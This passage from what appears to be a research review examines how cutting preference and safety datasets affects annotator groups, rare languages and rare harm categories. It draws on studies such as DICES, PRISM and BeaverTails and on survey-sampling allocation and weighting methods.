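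*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. Among the 23 Black annotators, 70 per cent called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White annotators. Even with this gap, race predicts individual answers imperfectly. Guessing "unsafe" for all 48 people would be right 52 per cent of the time, and guessing it only for the Black annotators would raise that to 67 per cent. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so the gap is probably smaller in most others.

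The main analysis combined DICES-350 with a larger set of ratings from the US and India, for a total of 252 annotators and 1,340 conversations. It used a Bayesian multilevel model with a baseline for each annotator (how readily that person calls things unsafe) and for each conversation. The model estimates the effects of race, gender, age and education, and of race in combination with the other three. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, which is useful for groups as small as the ten Indigenous annotators.

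Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone once the model included combinations of the two. Among East Asian annotators, women reported fewer unsafe conversations than men, while among South Asian and White annotators, women reported more. The conversation's severity also mattered. Indigenous annotators' estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20 per cent for conversations that experts had rated benign to 53 per cent for those rated extreme. For White annotators, it rose by only 11 percentage points.

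Combining attributes therefore revealed patterns that single attributes hid, but the model with combinations predicted ratings only about as well as the model without them. Demographics also left most of the variation between individuals unexplained. On the model's underlying scale, the standard deviation of annotators' personal baselines was about 0.85 without demographics, 0.90 with them, and 0.81 with the combinations added. It should have dropped sharply if demographics accounted for most of the differences between people. These values are derived from the paper's tables, and the comparison is rough because the first model appears to include annotators who did not report their race. The model's fixed terms explain about 30 per cent of the variation in ratings, according to the paper. But those terms include the phase of data collection, and one phase had more unsafe conversations than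 the others, so this figure does not measure the effect of demographics alone.

### Agreement within groups and across them

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, then divided agreement within the group by agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference. To check whether a result could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the annotators and counted how often a random group produced a result as extreme.

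The table shows the racial group and the combinations of race and gender that had significant ratios in DICES-350.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Latine annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
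| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender had no significant effect on their own. Of the ratios in the table, only the one for White men remained significant after a correction for the large number of tests. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, which explains much of their agreement.

Agreement is low throughout the table. Even Latine women, the most cohesive group, were much closer to chance than to consensus. Asian women agreed more with annotators outside their group than with each other. A quota for Asian women would therefore preserve a range of opinions rather than a shared one, and any single Asian woman would represent the others poorly.

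Region seems to matter more than age or gender did in DICES-350. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from eight world regions judged whether 4,554 social media comments were offensive. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, the highest being 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa. But agreement within that region was only 0.142, so a group can have a high ratio even when its members disagree a great deal with each other.

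### What people ask, and which models they like

Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts in PRISM, a preference dataset, into 22 topics and estimated how the chance of raising each topic varied with gender, age, birthplace, ethnicity and religion. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11 per cent of the estimates were statistically significant, at a threshold where about 1 per cent would be expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and people from every other region asked about abortion less than Americans did.

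These differences affect whose pairs a cut removes, even if everyone agrees on which answers are good. For example, a selection rule that drops most prompts about gender identity would remove a larger share of women's pairs than of men's. The effect would usually be modest, because 84 per cent of the small clusters of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample.

Model rankings also differed for the US. Chance is a less likely explanation there than for Asia and Africa, because several hundred participants lived in the US. Google's palm-2 ranked four places lower among them than overall. But rankings also varied with the subject of conversation. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while claude-2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation but not the topics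 within each type, so a regional difference may partly reflect what people there asked about rather than what they like.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether group differences carry over into a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were related to gender, and a model without safety filtering wrote the answers.

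The researchers tested whether gender, age, politics and ethnicity predicted ratings of each of the five qualities, and found a significant effect in seven of the 20 combinations. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages probably refer to odds, because they come from a statistical model for ordered categories. If so, where a woman has a 50 per cent chance of rating an answer above a given level of toxicity, a comparable man has about a 45 per cent chance. Agreement on toxicity within each of the gender, political and ethnic groups that the researchers later compared was between 0.33 and 0.44, which is higher than in DICES-350 but still far from consensus.

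They then used DPO to train separate models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven starting models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

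Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training, about seven times the gap between women's and men's feedback. How the team handled disagreement mattered more than that gap, since training on the majority's verdict instead of on every rating reduced the improvement by 0.084.

The experiment is unusually direct evidence that the mix of annotators changes a model's behaviour. It is also an extreme case, because each model's feedback came entirely from one group. A cut that moved a group's share by a few percentage points would presumably have a much smaller effect. The scores also don't show which model each group would prefer. Black participants gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on it. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard, which may be closer to some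 groups' idea of emotional awareness than to others'.

### Why a real group difference can be a poor guide to individuals

Suppose two groups of 500 annotators judge the same pair of answers, and 55 per cent of the first group prefer A, compared with 45 per cent of the second. The gap of 10 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. But knowing an annotator's group would let someone guess that person's choice correctly only 55 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent. Group membership explains 1 per cent of the variance in choices. Recruiting more annotators would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not make individuals easier to predict.

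Now suppose a filter drops every choice of B, as a rule based on margins might. It keeps 275 choices from the first group and 225 from the second, so their retention ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. A check by demographic group would show only this small difference, even though the subset has lost the opinion of half the annotators. Rebalancing the subset so that each group again supplied half of it would not restore any choices of B.

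Grouping the same people by their earlier judgements could reveal the loss. If 90 per cent of one half and 10 per cent of the other preferred A, the filter would keep 450 choices from the first half and 50 from the second, giving retention ratios of 1.8 and 0.2.

### Do demographics help once individuals are known?

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 US annotators. The annotators rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness and sentiment, and chatbot conversations for safety (from DICES-350). The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, in a form similar to a reward model, to predict each annotator's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the annotator, or both.

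For new texts judged by annotators in the training data, demographics improved predictions slightly on all five tasks. The annotator's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to it made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, demographics gave a negligible improvement over the text alone. This second test is more relevant to strata, because a demographic quota assumes that what holds for some members of a group also holds for others.

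To explain the small improvement on familiar annotators, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of attributes from those with a common one. In the offensiveness data, for instance, only one annotator was an Asian man aged 30 to 34 with a college degree, while 17 were White women in their fifties with college degrees. Most of the improvement came from people with unique combinations, apparently because the model used their demographics to identify them and learned their individual habits.

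Detailed combinations of attributes can look more useful than they are, because each added attribute makes more annotators unique and so makes it easier for a model to identify individuals it has already seen. Only a test on new annotators can distinguish this effect from a real group pattern.

Studies disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues note that an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues do not settle why. They also point to evidence that group effects are strongest when the content concerns the annotators' own identity, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic text. An average over thousands of ordinary emails and tweets could hide such effects.

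### Past ratings and descriptions of values

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared demographics with a person's past ratings and with a value profile, a short description of the person's values that a language model had inferred from those ratings. They trained a model on half the annotators in each dataset, then measured how much each kind of information reduced its prediction error on the other half.

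Past ratings were the most helpful information on all four large datasets. The best value profiles preserved more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the ratings. Demographics generally improved predictions only slightly, and not by a statistically significant amount, even when the model received every available attribute. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of US political opinion, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics did better than value profiles.

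PRISM, one of two smaller datasets in the comparison, had only about 8,000 choices, so its results were too noisy to rank the kinds of information with any confidence. The finding that past judgements predict better than demographics is therefore well supported for safety and hate speech, but remains an inference for preference pairs.

Sorensen and colleagues also grouped annotators whose ratings fitted the same value profile. In the larger part of DICES, two such clusters captured 60 per cent of the useful information about individuals and predicted ratings better than grouping people by country. The clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to toxic language. When annotators were divided into four clusters, each demographic group was spread almost evenly among them. In OpinionQA, by contrast, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals,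 although the clustering method was given no information about anyone's politics. So differences of opinion follow demographic lines on some subjects but not on others.

### What to stratify on

When a dataset is cut after labelling, annotators' past judgements are the most promising basis for strata, because they predict preferences best and are already in the dataset. Unlike NUTMEG, the clustering method does not need several people to have rated the same item, so a team could use it on PRISM. However, a cluster may reflect something unimportant, such as a liking for short answers, or careless annotation rather than sincere dissent.

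Clustering annotators by their past judgements can also overlook small groups, so it preserves common kinds of dissent more easily than rare ones. Sorensen and colleagues chose clusters from 100 randomly sampled value profiles to minimise the total prediction error. A group that makes up 1 per cent of annotators would have no profile among those 100 about 37 per cent of the time. Even if it had one, a method that picks only two, four or eight clusters would usually leave it out, because dividing the majority again would reduce the total error more.

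If the cut comes before labelling, there are no past judgements to use, but a team can ask people about their values. Before talking to any models, PRISM's participants stated how much they cared about various qualities in a model. Kirk and colleagues found that these statements correlated only weakly with how people later rated the same qualities in conversation. Some of the questions would also make poor strata because nearly everyone gave the same answer. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions varied much more on whether a model should reflect the user's values (average 54, standard deviation 26). The OpinionQA results suggest asking about views close to the subject in dispute, such as political ideology for political prompts.

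Demographics are weaker predictors, but teams still have reasons to record them and set a minimum number of annotators for each group. With demographic records, a team can tell when a group is missing from the data, which it can't tell from clusters of similar ratings. Demographics may also matter a great deal for the few prompts that directly concern a group, as the lynching example suggests. And if annotators have what Coyne calls authority, a group's claim to be included doesn't depend on whether its members agree.

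Because members of a group disagree so much, the minimum for each group should require several people, not just many pairs from one person. This limits how finely a team can divide its annotators. DICES-350 was designed to have equal numbers of annotators in every combination of four racial groups and three age groups, but it ended up with only two White millennials.

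## What happens to rare languages, cultures and kinds of harm?

A cut can preserve every annotator group's share of the data and still remove most of the prompts in a rare language or about an unusual kind of harm. Nobody appears to have published retention ratios for languages or harm categories in a pruned preference dataset. The evidence comes from counts of the contents of full datasets, arithmetic on those counts, and studies of filters on other kinds of data.

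### How little there is to cut

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 20 safety datasets separately for Hausa, Swahili and French, which represent languages with few, moderate and plentiful resources. Most of the datasets contain labelled social media posts or prompts rather than preference pairs, so the audit covers safety material in general. In the table, "native" means that people wrote the material in that language, and "adapted" means that native speakers adjusted a translation to their culture.

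| Kind of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

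These datasets have no Hausa material on self-harm, so cutting them to a subset can't remove any. Onuoha and colleagues argue that translated data is a poor substitute for native data on self-harm and sexual content in particular, because speakers often refer to these subjects through idioms and hints. The gaps don't depend only on how well-resourced a language is. Swahili has native misinformation data because of a project on an election, while French has none.

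Published sizes can also overstate how much data is available. The paper on TukaBench, a set of safety prompts, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the release contains 300. A random 10 per cent of the release would be 30 prompts, and a random 1 per cent would be three. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, so merging them and removing duplicates would leave much less data than their combined total.

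Filtering by quality could widen the gaps between languages. UbuntuGuard, another dataset, used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili and set 70 as the lowest acceptable quality score. Translated policy documents scored 93 in Swahili but 66 in Hausa, and UbuntuGuard kept the Hausa documents anyway. Enforcing the threshold for each language would have removed only the Hausa ones.

### What a cut leaves of the rarest harm

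*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a public dataset of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, with several answers to each. Annotators marked each answer as safe or as harmful in one or more of 14 ways, then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. This produced 333,963 safety labels and, for each ranking, 361,903 preference pairs.

The harm categories differ greatly in size. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports 88,589 labels for violence and incitement, the largest category. Child abuse, the smallest, has 1,840, or 0.55 per cent of the total. Self-harm has 2,256, and terrorism and organised crime has 2,735.

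The 1,840 child abuse labels cover far fewer distinct answers, because several annotators labelled each answer. The dataset has 99,734 distinct answers to 16,851 prompts, an average of 3.3 labels per answer and 5.9 answers per prompt. At those averages, the child abuse labels cover about 550 answers to as few as 93 prompts. They would cover more prompts if annotators judged only some of each prompt's answers harmful. The table uses these estimates to show what random cuts would leave of the category.

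| What the team draws | Full dataset | 10% cut | 1% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 1,840 | 184 | 18 |
| Answers, with all their labels | about 550 | 55 | 5 or 6 |
| Prompts, with all their answers | about 93 | 9 | 1 |

A 1 per cent draw of prompts would miss the category about 39 per cent of the time, while a 1 per cent draw of labels would still include about 886 for violence. These calculations use safety labels, but the preference pairs come from the same prompts, so a draw of prompts would reduce them in the same way.

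*STAR-1* (2025) describes a safety training set of 1,000 examples, selected from source pools that included 185,100 examples from BeaverTails. Child abuse accounts for about 1 per cent of the harmful labels in BeaverTails, so a random sample of 1,000 of those labels would include about ten for child abuse.

A subset can preserve a broad category's share of the data and still lose every example of a rare harm within it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, 67 per cent of the safety prompts belong to one category, "Illicit", which covers everything from general wrongdoing to biological and chemical weapons. A subset could keep that category at 67 per cent and contain no prompts about biological weapons.

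Random cuts keep the same share of every category on average, but safety filters may keep more of some categories than others. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to keep only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. It kept 10,931 (11.8 per cent) of the 92,840 pairs from HH and a newer dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. There was good reason to filter, because even the preferred answer was unsafe in 82 per cent of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Annotators had picked the safer of two answers, which was not necessarily safe. But the filter kept 16 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8 per cent of HH pairs, which gives retention ratios of 1.36 and 0.68.

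The same rule could keep a larger share of the data on some kinds of harm than on others. Suppose a model's answers are unsafe 50 per cent of the time on one subject and 90 per cent of the time on another, and its two answers to each prompt are independent. Exactly one answer would be safe in 50 per cent of pairs on the first subject, but in only 18 per cent on the second. A filter that keeps only these pairs would therefore remove more of the data on the second subject, where the model gives unsafe answers more often.

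### When no answer expresses what people want

A dataset can also miss a culture's preferences because nobody offered its members an answer they liked. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

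For most prompts, the values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

People in every country differed widely on both scales. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive region, compared with 41 per cent of people's scores.

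This uniformity affects preference data because annotators usually compare answers that models generated independently. Averaged over the models, a set of four such answers included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", a technique they call negatively correlated sampling. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53 per cent. These percentages are approximate because a GPT-4o judge classified the answers, and it was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on answers with known values.

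How a team generates answers can therefore matter more than how much data it keeps. By these figures, if a team deliberately varied the answers, a random quarter of its dataset would contain as many sets with a traditional answer as a full dataset of ordinary answers.

PRISM's answers came from 21 models, but Zhang and colleagues found that four alignment methods, including DPO, all struggled to use those answers to move models toward any of four kinds of values. The methods worked much better with varied answers from one model, so some preferences were missing from PRISM before any cut.

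The researchers used varied answers to collect their own dataset, Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its sets of answers have at least ten annotators each, so researchers can study disagreement about identical answers, which PRISM rarely allows. A team that cuts the data to a random 10 per cent of these sets keeps every judgement in each remaining set. If it keeps a random 10 per cent of individual judgements instead, a set with ten annotators retains one on average, and only about a quarter of such sets retain two or more.

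The values that models expressed also varied with the language of the answer. Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, though less strongly, while some models shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi. Cutting most of the Hindi from a dataset could therefore also remove some of its least common values.

### Which regions and identities a quality filter removed

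In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured how an automatic filter treats different cultures, though they studied captioned images rather than preference pairs. The filter comes from DataComp, a project that builds training datasets from images and captions on the web. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image, and keeps the best-matching 30 per cent of pairs. Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs and compared how often it kept those related to different groups.

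In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5 per cent were in English, and 48 per cent of those passed. If 30 per cent of the whole sample passed, English grew to about 57 per cent of the data, a retention ratio of 1.6. All other languages together had a ratio of about 0.67. Among them, Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French passed most often, and languages that were already rarer tended to lose a larger share. CLIP was trained on English captions, which probably explains much of the difference. Websites from non-Western countries also passed less often.

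Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. Among images of a single face, software classed 42.1 per cent more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9 per cent more afterwards. The female share fell only from about 41 to 38 per cent, a retention ratio of 0.92.

Filtering did not always disadvantage minorities. When Hong and colleagues matched faces to a set of reference photographs, images closest to those of Black people passed the filter most often, more often than images closest to those of White people. Images closest to those of Asian people passed least often.

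The researchers inferred identities from words, faces and web addresses, and some websites have better captions than others, so the results don't show that CLIP rejected images because of who was in them. A reward model trained mostly on English could have a similar weakness when it scores preference pairs in other languages, but results from captions can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

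### Keeping rare categories on purpose

Cuts can also protect rare categories. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,918,565 examples to train a guardrail model, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content. They had another model relabel every example and kept those where the new label matched the old one. When the labels differed, they ran the model three more times, sent unanimous changes to experts and relabelled split decisions as "borderline". This left 1,121,574 examples. They then balanced the safety labels and sampled from nine risk categories so that the common ones would not crowd out the rare ones. The final dataset has 811,897 examples, 42 per cent of the original.

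Giving doubtful examples their own label preserves information that HelpSteer3's rule discards, although the doubt here came from a model rather than from disagreement between people. The overall figure of 42 per cent doesn't show what share of any one category was kept. The experiments compared different labels and training stages but did not compare balanced with unbalanced data, so they don't show how much the balancing helped. The balancing also did not extend to everything rare, and prompts that use deliberate attack techniques make up only 1.35 per cent of the final dataset.

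Balancing the categories can change their counts a great deal. A random 1 per cent of BeaverTails would have about 1,850 harmful labels, 18 of them for child abuse. Dividing the same 1,850 equally among the 14 categories would give each about 132, ignoring overlap between them. Most of the reallocated labels would come from violence, which would fall from 886 to 132.

Overlap makes such quotas harder to set. Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, give the example of a photograph of a dog and a car, which takes one place in the subset but counts toward two categories. A prompt about selling drugs to fund terrorism would do the same. Their method gives each category q a score, d_q, which rises with the number and variety of its examples in the subset. It then looks for the subset with the highest value of:

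−τ × log(average of e^(−d_q / τ) over all categories)

When the constant τ is small, this value stays close to the score of the weakest category, so improving that category helps most.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by training simple image classifiers on the subsets. In one dataset, the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest. With 200 images chosen at random, accuracy averaged over the classes was 69.6 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for the new method. Across their tests on datasets with classes of unequal size, accuracy on the rarest 30 per cent of classes rose from 2–35 per cent to 40–96 per cent.

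A much simpler rule did about as well, reaching 90.6 per cent in the same test. It repeatedly adds a random example from whichever category has the fewest so far. The new method did better on the rarest classes in five of eight comparisons planned in advance, but it usually lost a little accuracy overall.

The method also has two weaknesses that matter for safety data. On a collection of cluttered photographs, it tended to select images with about six labels each, and a classifier trained on these did worse than one trained on random images. A similar rule for harm might select prompts that mix several harms over clear examples of one. The method failed, too, when there were more categories than images to select. With 1,203 categories and 400 images, it covered 14 rare categories, while the simpler rule covered 164. Safety data can easily have this many categories relative to the size of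 the subset, since 14 kinds of harm in 30 languages make 420 combinations.

### Why rare harms differ from rare tastes

If 1 per cent of annotators like short answers, it is defensible to give their preferences 1 per cent of the subset. The same reasoning fails for a kind of harm that appears in 1 per cent of prompts, because its importance depends on how much damage a bad answer could do.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) divides harm into three levels. People can recover from minor harm without outside help. Moderate harm may seriously injure or even kill individuals and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups, and recovery takes national or international resources. A category such as cybercrime can span all three levels, from online pranks to attacks on vital infrastructure. The researchers generated prompts separately for each of 19 categories,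 three at a time, in order of increasing severity. The mix of prompts therefore reflects what they wanted to cover, not how often users ask about each subject.

Suppose 1 per cent of harmful requests are severe, and a bad answer to one of them does 1,000 times as much damage as a bad answer to any other. If a model fails on 1 per cent of each kind, the severe requests account for about 91 per cent of the expected damage. In a subset that matched the frequency of requests, they would make up 1 per cent of the examples.

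More severe harms also call for a lower failure rate, so a team needs more test prompts to check that a model meets it. If a model passes all 18 of 18 independent test prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Passing 184 lowers that limit to 1.6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts, far more than the full BeaverTails dataset has on child abuse.

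Training may need fewer examples than testing, because refusal can carry over from one harm to another. A model that has learned not to help with violence may also refuse to help with terrorism. But data from people who disagree with a minority's taste can't show a model what that taste is.

Refusal carries over less reliably between languages. Onuoha and colleagues cite a test in which models refused about 90 per cent of dangerous prompts in English but only about 40 per cent in Hausa, though it had just 14 prompts per language. They also cite a 2026 study in which commercial models had become much better at resisting harmful requests translated into low-resource languages and sent in one message. When the requests unfolded over a conversation, the models gave harmful answers 42 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model and language. The audit found almost no conversational data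 of this kind in Hausa or Swahili except synthetic, machine-translated data, but it did not test whether the shortage causes the failures.

Annotators don't always agree about harm. In BeaverTails, they agreed 82 per cent of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61 per cent on which of two answers was less harmful. So a team that adds examples of a rare harm still has to decide whose judgements to use.

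## How do surveys keep small groups in a small sample?

National statistical offices often need figures for a small region or a minority as well as for the whole country, but their samples cover only a tiny part of the population. They decide in advance how many places in the sample each group gets, and record every unit's chance of selection so that they can correct for any imbalance afterwards. A team cutting a preference dataset could do the same, although nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from surveys of people, households and businesses.

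Suppose a team can sample only 1,000 people from a population of a million, in which three groups make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent. Each sampled person judges only one pair of answers.

### Dividing the places among the groups

A simple random sample of 1,000 people would include ten from the smallest group on average, but the number would usually fall between 4 and 17. Stratified sampling removes this variation. The team divides the population into strata, non-overlapping groups that together include everybody, and draws a set number of people at random from each. *Stratification by Size Revisited*, by Dorfman and Valliant, gives two essential purposes for stratification, which are to control how many people come from each subpopulation and to make estimates more precise.

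Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the population:

n_h = n × N_h / N

Here n is the size of the sample, N is the size of the population, and n_h and N_h are the same quantities for stratum h. The three groups get 900, 90 and 10 places. Ten people can't show much about a group. If its members are evenly divided between answers A and B, the margin of error on the group's estimated split is about 31 percentage points. (This is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n_h), the usual 95 per cent range, and has nothing to do with the score margins of preference pairs.)

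Equal allocation gives each of the H strata n / H places, or 333 here. The smallest group's margin of error falls to about 5 points, but the group that makes up nine tenths of the population gets only a third of the places. Estimates for the whole population are therefore only about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 407 judgements, even though 1,000 were collected.

Power allocation lies between these two. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, give a simple form:

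n_h = n × N_h^p / (sum of N^p over all strata)

Setting p to 1 gives proportional allocation, and 0 gives equal allocation. With p at one half, the places are proportional to the square roots of the group sizes, or about 703, 222 and 74. Michael Bankier's original 1988 version uses X_h^q × CV_h in place of N_h^p. X_h is any measure of a stratum's size or importance, and CV_h is the standard deviation of the quantity of interest divided by its mean, so strata with more relative variation get more places. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa (2018) point out in *Optimizing a mixed allocation* that Bankier gave no method for choosing q. The choice depends on how much the small groups matter.

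A team can also set a minimum count per group and divide the remaining places in proportion to group size. Another option, usually named after Leslie Kish, gives equal importance to estimating the whole population's average and an average in which every group counts the same. If opinions vary equally within each group, the sum of the two variances is smallest when n_h, the number of people sampled from group h, is proportional to √(W_h² + 1/H²), where W_h is the group's share of the population and H is the number of groups.

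| Allocation | 90% group | 9% group | 1% group | Margin of error, 1% group | Effective sample size, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 31 points | 1,000 |
| Minimum of 100 per group | 800 | 100 | 100 | 10 points | 914 |
| Square root | 703 | 222 | 74 | 11 points | 841 |
| Kish's compromise | 586 | 211 | 203 | 7 points | 703 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 333 | 5 points | 407 |

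The minimum count does better than the square-root rule for both the smallest group and the whole population, but the middle group's margin of error is about 10 points instead of 7. Giving the smallest group ten times as many places reduces the effective sample size for the whole population by less than a tenth. *Multipurpose sample designs* (Kish, 1988) explains that such favorable trade-offs are common because most optima are very flat, so a design can move some way from the best allocation for one purpose without losing much.

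Molefe and Clark's calculations for the 26 Swiss cantons support this. The cantons' populations ranged from 15,000 to 1.23 million, so a proportional sample of 10,000 would include only about 21 people from the smallest. Molefe and Clark added up the expected errors for all the cantons, weighting each by its population. The best power allocation matched the true optimum to three decimal places, and its total error was 11 per cent lower than with proportional allocation and 21 per cent lower than with equal allocation. Guaranteeing every canton at least 113 people raised the total error by only about 0.1 per cent.

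Keto and Pahkinen (2017), in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, simulated samples of 112 from 9,815 Finnish apartments for sale in 14 districts. Equal allocation took eight apartments from each district. Proportional allocation took two from the smallest district, Porvoo, and 14 from the largest. The typical error in Porvoo's estimated total price was 13.4 per cent with equal allocation and 19.8 per cent with proportional. Equal allocation raised the error in the largest district from 10.6 to 13.4 per cent, but made almost no difference for the whole market (6.1 against 6.0 per cent). The estimates for each district also used data from other districts, a technique called small area estimation, and the errors would be larger without it.

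### Why the most precise allocation can neglect a small group

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the error of the estimate for the whole population:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / (sum of N × S over all strata)

S_h is the standard deviation within the stratum. A group whose members nearly always agree needs few places, because a few members represent the rest well. Suppose 90 per cent of the majority prefer the same answer, while the two smaller groups are evenly divided. The standard deviations are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and the groups get about 844, 141 and 16 places. The smallest group gets only six more places than under proportional allocation, even though its opinions vary as much as possible.

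The Finnish data show the same pattern. With apartment size as a stand-in for price, Neyman allocation raised Helsinki's places in the sample from 7 to 16, because apartment sizes there varied so much, and left Porvoo with 2.

If some groups cost more to reach, the optimal allocation also divides each group's term by the square root of its cost per unit. A group whose annotators cost four times as much to recruit then gets half the weight it would otherwise get. This is efficient for estimating the overall average, but it works against speakers of a rare language, who may be both few and expensive to find. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (2026) shows that matching the sample to the population can also be far from the best use of a budget when sources differ in cost and composition.

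Neyman allocation is also designed to estimate one quantity, and Rebecq and Merly-Alpa note that it can give poor estimates of unrelated ones. They also note that France's statistical institute often averages it with proportional allocation in business surveys. The problem is acute for preference data because one subset has to cover thousands of subjects, and the group that disagrees about religion may not be the group that disagrees about travel advice.

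### Correcting for oversampling

Equal allocation over-represents the smallest group, so a plain average of the 1,000 judgements would be wrong for the population. Suppose 20 per cent of the majority, 50 per cent of the middle group and 80 per cent of the smallest group prefer answer B. Then 23.3 per cent of the population prefers B, but the plain average is 50 per cent.

Design weights correct this. Haziza and Beaumont (2017), in *Construction of Weights in Surveys*, define a unit's design weight as one divided by its inclusion probability, π_k. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, adds up the weighted values:

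estimated total = sum of y_k / π_k over the sample

In the example, y_k is 1 if person k prefers B and 0 otherwise. Members of the three groups have a 1 in 2,700, 1 in 270 and 1 in 30 chance of being selected, so their weights are 2,700, 270 and 30. The weighted totals for B are 180,000, 45,000 and 8,000, which add up to 233,000 people in a million, the correct 23.3 per cent.

Real samples vary around this figure but are right on average. Someone with a 1 in 30 chance of selection enters one sample in 30 and counts 30 times in it, so on average that person counts once. The same is true of every person, whatever quantity is being totaled, so oversampling doesn't bias the total. This also holds for averages over a dataset, such as the average DPO loss of a fixed model.

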